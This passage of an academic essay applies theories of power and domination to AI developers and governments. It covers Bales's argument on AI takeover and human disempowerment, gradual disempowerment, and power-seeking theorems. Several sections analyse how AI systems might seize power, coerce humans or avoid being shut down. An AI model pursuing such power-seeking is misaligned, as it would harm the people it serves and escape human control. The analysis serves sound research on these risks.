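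Pettit adds that the dominating agent must know it has the means to interfere, because an agent that doesn't know this is not really able to interfere. So a developer that has never thought to look for the flaw in the tax office's software does not yet dominate anyone through it. Pettit is also willing to assume that if the domination of a collective body matters, it matters because of its effect on the individuals within that body. A company's hold over a ministry would then be a problem for the people who work there and, by extension, for the citizens the ministry serves.

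### Bales's argument

It is tempting to skip all this and argue that if AI companies are gaining power, everyone else must be losing it. The philosopher Adam Bales, in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, examines an argument of this form. His power-holders are AI systems that seize power for themselves, not companies. The argument runs:

1. Whenever one party gains power, another loses it.
2. AI systems will gain a great deal of power.
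3. Therefore humans will lose power.

The word "power" has different meanings in the first two steps. The second step usually relies on Carlsmith's argument that almost any goal gives an AI system a reason to acquire power, in the sense of power-to. But the first step is false if "power" means power-to. For example, a researcher who finds a cure for cancer may become rich, and the patients who recover can also do more than before.

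The first step is more plausible for power-over, which is always power over somebody, but it still needs a qualification. Bales borrows the philosopher Amy Allen's example of an honourable basketball coach who decides how the team trains and who plays where, with the players' consent and for their good. The coach has power over the players but does not disempower them. They would lose only if the coach's power were illegitimate, which is what Bales means by domination. He avoids calling even domination zero-sum, because that would require a common unit for measuring one side's gain and the other's loss.

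A person who has made this mistake will usually be able to say what the company has gained but not who has lost which capacity. To repair the argument, they have to show either that the power-holder will dominate people, or that people will lose something because of how it acquires or uses its power-to. Bales works through both possibilities for three forms of disempowerment:

| Form | What people lose | What would lead AI systems to cause it |
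|---|---|---|
| Domination | Freedom from another's illegitimate control | They want human labour, or want to stop humans from threatening them, and force serves these ends better than trade |
| Incapacitation | The capacity to build a flourishing life, including food, shelter and social ties | Their goals are so large that they overwork people, repress even minor interference, or take the resources people live on |
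| Disenfranchisement | Humanity's influence over the direction of civilisation | Their goals reach far into the future and need most of civilisation's resources |

The condition about force applies to domination that AI systems actively exercise. Bales thinks that if AI systems already controlled armies and economies and could ignore human interests, people would plausibly suffer domination even if the systems never gave an order.

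Bales doubts that force would always be the better choice. Countries often benefit from one another's labour by trading, because war is expensive even for the winner and ruins the trade. An AI system that attacked people would risk being shut down, and its victims might have AI systems on their side. Peaceful trade could still give one side power over the other. Bales mentions critics who say this of the US-backed Bretton Woods institutions and China's Belt and Road programme. But anyone who relies on this possibility has to explain how the trade would disempower people.

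Control over people is also useful to an AI system only within a certain range of capability, which Bales calls the Goldilocks zone. A weak system cannot get control. A very strong one may have no reason to seek it, because it can do all the work better itself and humans pose no threat to it. If AI improves gradually, it will probably pass through the zone. But the zone may not exist if any system strong enough to control people is also strong enough not to need them.

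People can lose out through a system's power-to without any such zone. A system that took all the farmland would leave people hungry without giving them any orders. People could also lose one kind of power and keep another. Bales imagines humans living well on Earth while AI systems use the rest of the galaxy to build a civilisation in which humans have no say, which would leave humans disenfranchised but not incapacitated.

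Bales concludes that radical disempowerment follows fairly easily from very strong assumptions about AI, but that the arguments for those assumptions are still speculative.

### If the power-holder is a company

Bales mentions that a group of people might use AI to seize power, but sets the possibility aside, so applying his premises to a company whose AI does what it is told goes beyond his paper. Doing so may still be worthwhile because, according to 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration*, some of the dynamics that could let AI systems seize power could also let the humans who control those systems do so.

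Some premises become easier to defend when applied to a company. We can believe that a company has aims, and that money and computing capacity help it achieve them, without a theory of machine goals. Bales also assumes that humans will voluntarily hand a great deal of power to AI systems. Ministries do the same for a company whenever they sign a contract with it.

This AI is obedient, so the premise that humans will fail to control its goals does not apply. The relevant question is whether anyone outside the company can control the company. *PowerBench* notes that developers' own policies forbid help with the illegitimate concentration of power. These policies may well restrain customers, but they restrain the developer less because it wrote them and can change them.

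The premise about very large goals is doubtful. A company may want ever more revenue, but the people who run it also want to stay out of prison and live in a functioning country. As long as the company earns its money from customers, ruining them would also reduce its revenue. Large-scale incapacitation is therefore harder to predict from a company's motives than from those of an AI system that wants unlimited resources.

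Force is even less promising for a company than for Bales's AI systems, because it would be a crime and the state could use its army to stop it, whereas the company already trades every day. The simplest version of Bales's argument, in which an agent gains by using force, is therefore weak here. The argument that a company could dominate people has to rest on customers' dependence, meaning whether they could leave and what the company could demand if they could not.

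The argument for domination is in one respect stronger for a company than for an independent AI system, because it can still apply at higher levels of capability. An AI system far stronger than humans might have nothing to fear from them. But a company's directors live in some country, whose government can arrest them and seize the company's data centres. Unless the company's AI could prevent that, the company might still want power over the government long after it had stopped needing anyone's labour.

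Bales defines disenfranchisement as a loss for humanity as a whole, so the rule of a single human dictator would not count. When judging a company, it makes more sense to define it as a particular population's loss of influence over the decisions that shape its future, whoever gains that influence.

An AI assistant that obeys the company can still reduce other people's power. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) formally analyzes an assistant that serves one user while affecting a bystander. It compares this assistant with a reference assistant by scoring the bystander's empowerment, which is roughly their ability to influence what happens. Suppose that some of the assistant's actions each lower this score by at least *δ* relative to the reference, and that the assistant chooses such actions more often than the reference does, by an amount *η*. The bystander then loses at least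 *ηδ* from those choices. If *G* is the bystander's net gain from all the other differences between the two assistants, the bystander is less empowered than with the reference assistant whenever *ηδ* is greater than *G*.

If ten extra actions each cause a loss of two units, and there is a gain of fifteen elsewhere, the bystander loses at least five units. The result depends on the reference point chosen, just as Dahl's definition depends on its baseline. For example, a ministry may be better off than it would be with no AI supplier, but worse off than with a supplier that could not cut it off.

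### A cure and a switch

Suppose a developer's model finds a cure for a common disease, and the developer publishes the formula so that any factory can make the pills. The developer gains money and prestige, and patients who were bedridden can work and travel. This resembles Pratto's transformational power, in which a stronger party builds up a weaker one's capacities, although her examples are parents, teachers and therapists, who are not selling anything. The makers of the old treatment lose income, and poor countries may struggle to pay for the pills. These losses are real, but they raise Lazar's question about fair distribution, because the developer has no power over anyone in this case.

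Now suppose that the cure works only if the developer's model calculates a new dose for each patient every month. The patients recover just as well, and the developer may have no more money than before. But it can now stop the treatment, so every patient and the health ministry depend on its goodwill. We couldn't detect this difference by measuring only how much the developer has achieved or how much money it has.

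Suppose next that a pensions ministry runs its payments on a developer's model, which the developer can switch off remotely. The ministry used to pay late and make mistakes, and now it pays on time. Its power-to has grown, and an official who only compared the service before and after the contract would report a pure gain. That is the opposite of the mistake Bales describes, and asking what would happen if the developer switched the model off would reveal it.

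By Lazar's measures, the developer's power over pensioners is high in degree, narrow in scope and spread over millions of people. By Pettit's standard, the developer dominates them if it can use the switch at will, even if it has been a friendly supplier for twenty years. Whether it can depends on details such as whether the ministry keeps a working copy of the system, how quickly it could move to another supplier, and how soon a court would act. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) argues similarly from human rights law that concentrated power is most problematic when the people affected cannot understand a decision, negotiate conditions, change provider or obtain a review.

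The ministry's government can hurt the developer too, by fining it or seizing its offices. There has already been a dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of War, which Stead and Hobbs describe as a "warning shot" about AI and concentrated power. If each side can do the other equal damage, it is unclear whether either dominates. Lazar's summary of power-over requires that A can significantly affect B "but not vice versa". MacRae, in *Does domination require unequal power?*, points out that if domination can occur between equals, we can no longer describe it as mastery or as a denial of equal status. The pensioners' position is clearer, because they cannot retaliate against the developer and their government's ability to do so does not help them pay this month's rent.

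The switch gives the company the capacity to block pension payments, but that alone does not let it overrule the government on licensing. The company would have to threaten to use the switch, and ministers would have to believe the threat and care more about uninterrupted payments than about the bill. They might well give way over a minor reporting rule, but they might seize the data centre instead if they considered the law vital. A company that expected this would be unlikely to make the threat.

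## Power in social structures, and telling power from luck

If a supplier threatened to switch off pension payments, an assessor could look for evidence of the threat. But often ministers drop a bill without being threatened, because of how they believe technology companies behave, and the company learns about it from the news. Structural theorists disagree about whose power is at work in such a case, and agential theorists disagree about whether the company had power or was only lucky.

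### Power without a powerful person

The French philosopher Michel Foucault did much to spread the idea that power need not belong to anybody. In *Discipline and Punish* (1975), he described how prisons, schools, barracks and factories taught people to supervise themselves. A prisoner behaves well because a guard might be watching, and the guard is supervised too. Foucault thought that such routines also produce the kinds of people they govern, such as the delinquent or the model pupil. Something similar could happen in AI policy if economists, journalists and civil servants all learn to describe their country as being in a race, because a minister who proposes a licence will then sound as if they want the country to lose.

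The philosopher Iris Marion Young was more interested in ordinary rules and markets. In *Responsibility for Justice* (2011), she imagined Sandy, a single mother who has to leave her flat because a developer is converting the building. Sandy needs a home within reach of her job, but landlords want a deposit of three months' rent, which she doesn't have. Everyone she deals with is decent and obeys the law, yet she may still end up homeless. The philosopher Sally Haslanger draws a related distinction between oppression by an agent, who wrongs somebody, and oppression by a structure. In *Lecture I*, Lazar (2024) cites Haslanger when defining social structures as, roughly, networks of roles, relationships, incentives, norms, shared attitudes and institutions. The outcomes stay much the same even when different people fill the roles.

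In *De-Facing Power* (2000), the political theorist Clarissa Hayward compared a school in a poor urban district with one in a rich suburb. She argued that power is a set of boundaries on what people can do, and that these constrain the teachers, who look powerful, as well as the pupils. On this view, such boundaries constrain both a government that depends on AI suppliers and the suppliers themselves, whose investors would punish them for turning down business.

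Susan Strange, a British scholar of international political economy, used "structural power" differently, to mean the capacity to shape the frameworks within which other actors operate, as Herrera (2026) explains in *Governing Artificial Intelligence as a Macro Socio-Technical Regime*. Herrera attributes this capacity to whoever controls the finance, cloud platforms, supply chains and technical standards on which AI depends. For example, if one developer's method of connecting AI systems to government databases becomes the standard, every later supplier has to build to it, without the developer having to persuade any of them.

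Abizadeh calls this "structuring power", the power of agents over structures, and uses "structure power" for the power of the structures themselves. An agential theorist can easily accept Strange's idea, because a technical standard is an outcome that some agent was able to bring about. Hayward's idea, however, conflicts with the agential account. People who say that a company has structural power may have either idea in mind, so it helps to ask whether the company could change the structure or only benefits from it.

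*AI Workers, Geopolitics, and Algorithmic Collective Action* (2025) also quotes Strange's view that states were once the masters of markets, but that on many crucial issues markets are now the masters of governments. Her claim concerns markets more than any company. *Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026) takes a more moderate position on AI, arguing that states can still regulate markets, control strategic inputs and impose costs, but that their authority no longer corresponds neatly to the most important sources of power.

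### Barnett and Duvall's four types

In *Power in International Politics*, the international relations scholars Barnett and Duvall (2005) try to fit all of this into one scheme. They define power as the production, in and through social relations, of effects that shape actors' capacities to determine their circumstances and fate. They classify power by whether it works through the dealings of existing actors or through the relations that make them the kinds of actors they are, and by whether the connection between actors is direct or diffuse. These two distinctions yield four types, which we can illustrate with a developer and a government.

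| Type | How it works | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Compulsory | One actor directly controls another's actions or circumstances | The developer cuts off a ministry's computers |
| Institutional | An actor affects distant others through rules and procedures that it does not own | A trade treaty that developers lobbied for years ago stops the government from demanding to see a model's code |
| Structural | Two positions exist only in relation to each other, and the relation gives them unequal capacities and shapes their interests | The state becomes a customer that cannot do its own work, and comes to see its supplier's success as its own |
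| Productive | Diffuse systems of meaning shape who people are and what they find thinkable | Officials think of themselves as "enablers of innovation", and a ban seems unprofessional |

Weber's and Dahl's definitions both fall under compulsory power. Barnett and Duvall don't require intention even for this kind of power, because civilians killed by a stray bomb have certainly experienced the bomber's power. They conclude that compulsory power is perhaps best understood from the perspective of the people subjected to it. By that standard, the developer whose faulty update stopped pension payments did have power over the pensioners, whereas Abizadeh would count the stoppage as an accident rather than as power.

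The scheme is a good checklist because it gives someone who has looked only for threats three other types of power to look for. Barnett and Duvall insist that the types can work together. The scheme is less useful for judging the test claim. Structural power, as they describe it, operates even when no actor is doing anything to control another, so finding it does not show that a company could defeat a determined government.

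### Whether power needs somebody to hold responsible

In John Steinbeck's novel *The Grapes of Wrath*, a tenant farmer wants to shoot whoever is evicting him. The tractor driver says his orders come from the bank, which gets its orders from the East, and wonders whether there is anybody to shoot. Hayward and Lukes titled their 2008 dialogue "Nobody to Shoot?"

Lukes argued that power belongs to agents, because when we call people powerful we hold them responsible for what they do or could prevent. Hayward replied that people made the rules that constrain the farmer and could remake them. If we speak of power only when someone is to blame, we start to treat every other constraint as if people had not made it and could not change it.

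Lukes's position also covers inaction. In *power and luck*, he and the sociologist LaDawn Haglund argue that failing to act can be an exercise of power if the agent could feasibly have acted and we can hold it responsible for not doing so. Their example is the United States declining to ratify the Kyoto Protocol on climate change. Similarly, suppose a developer knows that ministers are about to drop a bill because they fear the developer will leave the country. If it has no plan to leave and could easily tell them so, we can hold it responsible for staying silent.

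Hayward is right that a constraint can be unjust when nobody is to blame for it, but it doesn't follow that the constraint is somebody's power, or that structures have power of their own. Young's work suggests a way to keep both points. She separated blame for the past from a forward-looking responsibility, shared by everyone who takes part in a process, to make its results less unjust. An assessor who finds no culprit can therefore conclude that the company did not impose the constraint and that the government should still address it, though a common mistake is to stop at the first conclusion.

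### Barry and Dowding on luck

On the agential side, Barry defined luck as the probability of getting what you want without trying, and decisiveness as the amount by which trying raises that probability. Suppose a company opposes a licensing bill that has a 60% chance of failing if the company does nothing and a 75% chance if it lobbies. The company's luck is 0.60 and its decisiveness is 0.15. Its power depends on how decisive it would still be if other people's preferences were less favourable. If voters, unions and rival companies all came to support the bill, the company's luck might fall to 0.05, but it would be powerful if lobbying could still raise the chance of defeat to 0.50.

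Powerful friends add to an agent's luck but not to its power. In Barry's example, as Lukes and Haglund report it, Mexico's interests may coincide with those of the United States more often than Costa Rica's do. That would make Mexico luckier than Costa Rica, but no more powerful.

Dowding noticed that some people are lucky in this way again and again. In an interview with Zan Boag for *New Philosopher* magazine, he traced the idea of systematic luck partly to the case of British farmers. After the Second World War, farmers made up about 2% of voters and were not concentrated in marginal constituencies, yet both Conservative and Labour governments did much of what they wanted. One explanation was that food supply mattered strategically, so the government wanted the same things as the farmers. Dowding thinks finance capitalists are in a similar position today. They could telephone ministers,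 but society mostly runs as they would like even when they don't.

Dowding also proposed a way to tell power from systematic luck. Powerful people can respond when somebody challenges their interests, whereas people who are only systematically lucky cannot. A group may be both powerful and lucky, and may not use its power because its luck makes that unnecessary. Dowding also warns against what he calls the blame fallacy, inferring from one group's powerlessness that another group must be holding it down. A large group may fail just because each member would rather leave the work to the others.

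### Lukes and Haglund's reply

Lukes and Haglund think that "luck" explains nothing here and obscures the political choices involved. It is no accident that rich people's positions exist or that they carry so much influence, even if a person may be lucky to have been born into one. Scandinavian countries have capitalists too, but they distribute income and welfare quite differently from other capitalist countries, so political choices must affect how much capitalists get.

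They also object that Dowding looks at a single moment. They cite John Gaventa's study of mining communities in Appalachia, where mine owners first won open fights, then controlled the agenda, and could eventually count on miners not to complain. A researcher who arrived at the end would have seen the owners get what they wanted without doing anything. Similarly, if a developer spent ten years and a great deal of money persuading politicians that regulation drives companies away, its effortless success in the eleventh year would not be luck.

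Dowding's reply to Boag, a fair answer to the complaint about the word, is that luck is not the same as chance. Most people would think someone who wins a million dollars at odds of a thousand to one is luckier than someone who wins a thousand dollars at ten million to one. He accepts that privilege reproduces itself, but he wants to preserve the difference between people who act to keep their privilege and a system that keeps it for them, because the two call for different interventions. For example, rules on lobbying will do nothing about privilege that a company keeps without lobbying.

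The historical objection is stronger, but it doesn't require a new kind of power. The mine owners' past victories were exercises of power in the ordinary sense, and an agential theorist can count them. The objection does show that an assessor has to look back further than the decision in question. Lukes and Haglund agree that nobody may assume power is behind every bad outcome, an assumption they call the paranoid fallacy. The remaining disagreement is about whether an agent who reliably benefits has power if they do nothing now and did nothing in the past to bring the benefit about.

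### Abizadeh's elicitory power

Abizadeh, who defends an agential account, thinks some of these agents do have power. He imagines a mafia godfather whose henchmen know him so well that they carry out his wishes before he expresses them. A policeman is building a case against him, and the henchmen kill the policeman without telling the godfather there was a problem. The godfather has done nothing, but lesser gangsters, who have to plead, bribe and check up on people, would still envy his power.

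His explanation starts from his test for unused power, which he calls the welcome test: whether the outcome would come about if the agent favoured it. Agential power in his strict sense must also work through the agent's intentional actions, and the agent's favouring the outcome must help explain the intention behind them. Elicitory power, such as the godfather's when he elicits the killing without carrying it out, has to pass only the welcome test. It counts as structural when the agent has it because of a position in a social structure.

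The welcome test requires the outcome to vary with what the agent prefers, so benefiting from an outcome isn't enough to pass. A person with clean tap water benefits from it every day, but the pipes would still deliver water if she came to prefer kombucha, so she benefits without having power. The godfather does have power, because his henchmen would leave the policeman alone if he wanted them to.

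Outcomes can follow a godfather's wishes even when he cannot punish disloyalty or has no standing intention to, so the ability to punish, a familiar kind of agential power, does not explain every case. Abizadeh grants that it does explain the case of a godfather with a standing intention to punish, who is like the farmer who stands ready with the rain machine. But another godfather may never have thought about how he would respond to disloyalty. Another may be a figurehead who cannot punish anyone, and whose men obey because rival gangs would destroy them if he fell. Another may be bedridden, with henchmen who have served him so long that they cannot imagine another life.

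Abizadeh then describes a capitalist who owns a giant corporation and would move it to whichever country had the lowest taxes. The government knows this and always keeps its taxes low. The capitalist has not threatened anyone and would mean no harm by leaving. He has elicitory power, because the government responds to what it expects him to want.

Abizadeh's most controversial case is a small businessman who cannot move for family reasons, though hundreds of others like him can. The government keeps taxes low to stop the others from leaving. The immobile businessman's preferences play no causal part in this decision, but Abizadeh says he has power because the outcome would vary with his preferences. If small businesses came to need educated workers, all their owners, including him, would prefer higher taxes to pay for schools, and the government would raise taxes.

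This goes too far. The tax rate follows the immobile man's preferences only as long as they change along with everyone else's. If he alone came to want better schools, the rate would not change. He is in the same position as Mexico in Barry's example, with preferences that happen to match those of agents whose preferences do affect the outcome. Abizadeh himself suspects that people with this kind of power are not proper targets of resentment. We can accept that the godfather and the giant corporation are powerful and still call the immobile man lucky.

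Whether elicitory power is agential depends on which part of the agential account one cares about. It belongs to an agent, concerns outcomes, and depends on what the agent wants, so roles and norms do not hold it themselves. But Gilabert defines agential power as control that the agent can exercise voluntarily, and the godfather may not even know what is going on. He can perhaps take control by telling his men to stop. A figurehead whose men ignore what he says and act on what they believe he wants could not stop them this way, so it is hard to see why the power is his.

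An assessor can apply the same test to a company by asking whether it could change the outcome by announcing a different preference. If so, the company has a capacity in the ordinary sense but is not using it. If not, the company is only a beneficiary of the outcome.

### A rule that nobody asked the government to drop

Suppose a government drafts a rule that would require developers to let inspectors test their models before release. An official estimates that the big developers would close their offices in the country, at a cost of 4,000 jobs, and the cabinet drops the rule. No company has written, telephoned or hinted. The accounts give different verdicts on the leading company:

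| Account | Verdict | What would change it |
|---|---|---|
| Dahl | The company exercised no power | Proof that it did something to change ministers' minds |
| Barry and Dowding | It was lucky, and systematically so if this keeps happening | Proof that it could have won if ministers had persisted, which would show power in reserve |
| Lukes and Haglund | It has power, because its position reliably makes governments serve its interests | Proof that it could not have acted otherwise, or that the result did not affect anyone's interests |
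| Abizadeh | It has elicitory power if the outcome follows its preferences | Proof that ministers would have dropped the rule whatever it wanted |
| Strange | It has power if it shaped the framework that makes leaving easy | Proof that others built that framework without it |
| Hayward | Power limited what the government could do, whoever benefited | Proof that the government was free to keep the rule at little cost |

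Several of these can be true together, and evidence can separate them.

We first need to know what the company wanted. A large developer may like pre-release inspections, because it can afford them and small rivals can't. In that case the company didn't want the rule dropped and wielded no power of any kind, even though the cabinet was thinking about the company the whole time.

An assessor could then check whether the government's choices follow the company's preferences, for example by finding a case where developers changed their minds about a rule and seeing whether governments changed theirs too. If ministers drop rules that developers oppose but keep similar ones that developers support, this is good evidence of elicitory power. If they drop both, they may just dislike regulation.

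*AI Workers, Geopolitics, and Algorithmic Collective Action* offers another rival explanation, that states have their own incentive to remove barriers for AI companies in the hope that the companies will add to national power. The company would then resemble the British farmers. We can test this by imagining that the company had signed a binding promise to stay. Ministers who had shelved the rule only because they feared the company would leave would bring it back, but ministers who wanted a national champion would not.

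It also matters whether the fear was well founded. A company can easily close its offices, but a data centre is hard to move, and a country with many paying customers is expensive to abandon. If the company could not afford to leave, its influence rests on a mistake and may disappear as soon as someone publishes the figures. Abizadeh's godfather would keep his power for as long as his men wrongly believed that he could punish them, and the company would likewise keep its power for as long as ministers wrongly believed that it could leave. By Dowding's test, the company would not have power even though it never made an empty threat, because it could not respond by leaving if ministers stopped giving way.

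Finally, an assessor should check that nobody asked. Board minutes might show that the company had already decided to leave if the rule passed, which would make it like the farmer with the machine. Or the request may have come years earlier and in general terms, and an official who expects companies to leave may have learned to expect it from the companies themselves. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) describes how AI companies link lighter rules at home to rivalry abroad. For instance, Mark Zuckerberg's talking points for his 2018 Senate testimony included a warning that breaking up Facebook would strengthen Chinese companies.

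We can conclude from these facts at most that the company probably has elicitory power over rules that ministers don't care much about. This doesn't establish the test claim, which requires the company to win against a government that uses its laws, courts and police. A cabinet that gives in because of an official's estimate hasn't used them. Elicitory power can still prevent such a contest from taking place.

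People can overestimate or underestimate a company's power at this step. Some credit the company with every decision that pleases it, though they usually cannot name a change in its wishes that would have changed the decision. Others attribute a decision to luck once they confirm that the company did not intervene, but they cannot say what would have happened if ministers had decided against the company.

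### Gradual disempowerment

In the cases so far, someone has at least gained from the structure. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes how people could lose their influence over society without any human or machine setting out to take it.

Kulveit and colleagues start from the claim that economies, states and cultures serve human interests reasonably well for two reasons. People deliberately steer them by voting, boycotting and choosing what to buy. These systems also need people to function, which Kulveit and colleagues think matters more. Labour has received around 60% of American national income for over a century, and consumers account for about 70% of spending. States need taxpayers, soldiers and citizens who mostly obey without force. Even a totalitarian state needs people to staff its secret police, and those people can refuse an order.

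If AI can do the work more cheaply, each of these ties weakens. Companies replace workers because their competitors do, and those that don't lose business. Governments automate offices and armies because other governments do. A state that draws its revenue from taxes on AI profits has less reason to listen to its citizens. Kulveit and colleagues compare such a state to rentier states, which rely on income from oil or similar sources and tend to be more independent of their people.

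Attempts to repair one system can weaken another. Suppose a government replaces lost wages with a generous payment to every citizen. People can buy food again, but they have become more dependent on the state's goodwill just as the state, which has lost the taxes on their wages, needs them less.

In what Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment, people may grow richer while their share of economic decisions shrinks. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to meet basic needs because AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* adds that people could keep formal authority after losing effective influence. It calls the loss permanent only if people also have no realistic way to regain that influence, so ordinary delegation to machines does not count as a catastrophe.

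An account of power that looks for powerful agents has trouble with gradual loss of control, which *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classifies as unintentional and involving many agents. An assessor who examined each company and ministry in turn might find that every one had made a sensible purchase. Some might even have become less free, because competition forced them to automate. The assessor would add up the gains in power, find nothing alarming, and miss the overall loss of control.

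The agential account can also consider losses of power. Disempowerment is the loss of a capacity, and a capacity can disappear without passing to anyone else. Dockworkers who can stop a port by striking have a blocking capacity, which they lose if machines load the ships, even if striking remains legal. Soldiers who could prevent a shooting by refusing to fire on a crowd lose that capacity when drones replace them. Taxpayers lose a blocking capacity when the state can manage without their taxes. Few of these people could block anything alone, so an assessor has to consider what they can do together, which a later step of the assessment measures.

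Some of the loss is harder to describe in this way. According to Kulveit and colleagues, states built schools partly because they needed educated workers and motivated soldiers. Parents who wanted schools got them without a fight because the state wanted them too. In Dowding's terms, the parents had systematic luck, and a state that closes schools it no longer needs ends that luck without reducing their power. On Abizadeh's account, whether the parents had power would depend on whether the state was responding to their wishes or its own needs. If a government provided schools because it feared unrest, the parents had elicitory power and have lost it, but if it would have built the schools anyway, they had only a benefit.

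Their children lose the same schools in either case. The distinction mainly helps people decide what to protect. Restoring a right to strike will not bring back a benefit that never depended on strikes. A legal guarantee of schooling will last only if people keep some means of enforcing it.

The forecast is uncertain. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of this scenario and a similar one, points out that such accounts assume uninterrupted progress in AI. The comparison with oil states is also imperfect. Norway was a settled democracy before it found oil and has remained one, which suggests that dependence on citizens matters less once strong institutions exist. Kulveit and colleagues could reply that Norway still needs Norwegians to run its courts and army.

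There may be early signs of this in how people use AI now. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) studies disempowerment in real conversations with language models. It suggests that if teams of people and AI work more cheaply than human teams, but produce work that reflects people's values less well, competition could spread that work through the economy. This could happen even though everyone involved chose to use the assistant.

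### Structures that somebody can edit

Gradual disempowerment is hard to stop partly because there is nobody who could be asked to stop it. Lazar thinks that algorithmic intermediaries, an important kind of social structure, are different. An algorithmic intermediary is a computer system through which people deal with one another, such as a search engine, a social network, an online marketplace or an AI assistant that drafts and summarises their messages. It can monitor these dealings and change them as they happen.

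Lazar compares ordinary laws to the banks of a river, which guide the water from outside. An intermediary is like the bonds between the water molecules, because it is part of the relationship itself. A messaging system, for example, can make it impossible to send someone a message that a law could only forbid.

Language and social norms also shape relationships from within, but they change slowly and no one can change them alone, so critics of structural power such as Young and Foucault find it hard to say who should do what. Lazar argues that algorithmic intermediaries are both structural and agential. They shape the dealings of billions of people, as a structure does, but the head of a company can alter them without anyone else's voluntary compliance. Lazar's example is Zuckerberg's decision to change Facebook's News Feed to reduce the spread of politically polarising posts.

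Lazar does not claim that such people can make society do as they like. Users resist and adapt, many of the effects are unintended, and the systems make some decisions that their makers neither foresee nor control. When a developer trains a language model on a list of general principles, the model does much of the interpreting. Lazar concludes that the model then also exercises power over users, though without being morally responsible for it.

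This means that some cases that look like luck involve power. If officials form their view of AI regulation from many sources, a company doesn't have power over that view merely because it benefits. Now suppose they form it largely through one company's assistant, which is slanted in the company's favor. The company may have had nothing to do with the slant and may never have noticed it. But once its engineers know about the slant and can remove or strengthen it in an afternoon, the company can shape what officials believe, and it is making a choice if it leaves the assistant unchanged.

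## Measuring and comparing capacities

If a developer's engineers can change the slant of an AI assistant that officials use, the developer has some power over what those officials believe. Anyone deciding whether to worry about this will want to know how much power the developer has, and whether a rival developer, a newspaper or the government has more. The comparison is hard because one company may be able to defeat a licensing bill but achieve nothing else in politics, while another can influence a dozen minor rules. Philosophers, computer scientists and voting theorists have all proposed ways to make such comparisons.

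### Ranking positions by what they make possible

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, the philosopher Christian Tarsney compares positions by the lotteries they make available. A lottery here is a probability distribution over final outcomes, such as a 40% chance that a bill fails and a 60% chance that it passes. Position A gives an agent at least as much power as position B if every lottery available from B is also available from A, a relation Tarsney calls inclusion. A gives strictly more power if it also offers a lottery that B does not.

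Suppose a company in position B can set the chance of a bill's failure anywhere between 10% and 40%, depending on how it lobbies. In position A, it could set the chance anywhere between 10% and 60%. A's range includes all of B's, so A gives the company more power. However, a company that wanted the bill to pass would gain nothing by moving from B to A, because the lowest chance of failure is 10% in both positions.

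Tarsney's second relation, interiority, requires A to extend B's range in every direction. A range of 5% to 60% would meet this condition, and any company that cared about the bill would then be better off in A. Tarsney suggests that money, energy and computing capacity can expand an agent's options in this way, because they help with almost any goal.

Inclusion and interiority can rarely rank two real positions, because each position usually offers something the other lacks. For example, a developer that moves its headquarters abroad may become able to keep a banned model on sale, but lose the access to ministers that let it amend bills.

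Tarsney ranks more pairs by allowing outcomes to be relabelled. Under permuted inclusion, A gives at least as much power as B if some consistent relabelling of the outcomes would make all of B's lotteries available from A. For example, suppose one company can set a bill's chance of failure anywhere between 10% and 40%, and another can set it between 60% and 90%. Swapping "passes" and "fails" for one company makes the two ranges identical, so the companies have equal power. Permuted interiority also requires B's relabelled lotteries to lie strictly inside A's range.

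Some pairs of capacities still can't be ranked. For example, one company might be able to set the chance of failure anywhere from 40% to 60%, and another anywhere from 0% to 10%. The first can change the chance of failure by more, but only the second can guarantee an outcome. Neither range fits inside the other, even if success and failure are swapped.

Relabelling suits Tarsney's purpose, which is to predict what an AI agent will do when nobody knows its goals. It is less suited to judging a company, because it treats control over a licensing law as equal to the same degree of control over the design of a ministry's letterhead.

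Tarsney also proves that no complete ranking of positions could reliably predict which of two positions an agent with randomly chosen goals is more likely to prefer. The proof compares two kinds of influence. Applied to a parliament choosing among four possible laws, they would look like this:

- **A veto.** The company can rule out one law, and each of the other three then has a chance of 1/3.
- **A sponsorship.** The company can raise one law's chance to 1/2, and each of the other three then has a chance of 1/6.

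A company that dislikes only one of the laws will prefer the veto, which removes that law for certain. A company that likes only one will prefer the sponsorship, because 1/2 is better than 1/3. A random company's choice therefore depends on whether companies tend to like most of the laws or few of them.

We could still impose a ranking. One measure Tarsney considers takes every possible set of outcomes, finds the highest probability the agent could give it, and averages these probabilities. For the four laws, the veto and the sponsorship both score about 0.65. The tie would not help a government worried about one of them in particular.

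The relations are most useful for comparing agents at the extremes. An agent that can bring about any outcome with certainty outranks every agent that can't. Companies and governments are in the middle, where the relations often don't determine which has more power.

### An average over goals

An earlier approach gives every position a number. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, understood power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. They published the final version in 2021. Their agent moves between states, and a goal is a reward function *R*, which assigns a number to each state. The agent collects rewards as it goes, and a discount rate *γ* between 0 and 1 makes later rewards count for less. Their measure, which they write in capitals, is:

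> POWER(*s*, *γ*) = ((1 − *γ*)/*γ*) × the average, over goals, of [*V\**(*s*, *γ*) − *R*(*s*)]

Here *V\** is the most reward the agent could collect starting from state *s*. Turner and colleagues subtract the reward for *s* itself because the agent has no control over where it starts. The fraction at the front stops the total from growing without limit as *γ* approaches 1.

An agent has more POWER in a state that gives it more options. If rewards are drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, a dead end has a POWER of 1/2, the average of a single draw. A state where the agent can either stay or move permanently to one other state has a POWER of 2/3, the average of the larger of two draws.

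These numbers depend on which goals we average over. If every goal rewarded only the dead end, the dead end would have the highest POWER. Turner and colleagues state that the measure "is sensitive to choice of distribution", but they prove that, in environments with certain symmetries, the state with more options scores at least as high under most distributions. They count distributions by swapping states, much as Tarsney later swapped outcomes.

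Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, raises five challenges to using the leading power-seeking theorems as evidence that AI agents will seek power. Tarsney points out that these theorems assume a particular kind of goal, a discounted sum of rewards.

The measure has other drawbacks for judging a company. We usually know roughly what a company wants, so its average success over all conceivable goals matters little. A firm with thousands of harmless options could score higher than one that can do a single dangerous thing. The model also treats other people as part of the environment, so a government can appear as a fixed chance that some move fails, but it cannot plan a response to the company.

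### Shares of votes and shares of power

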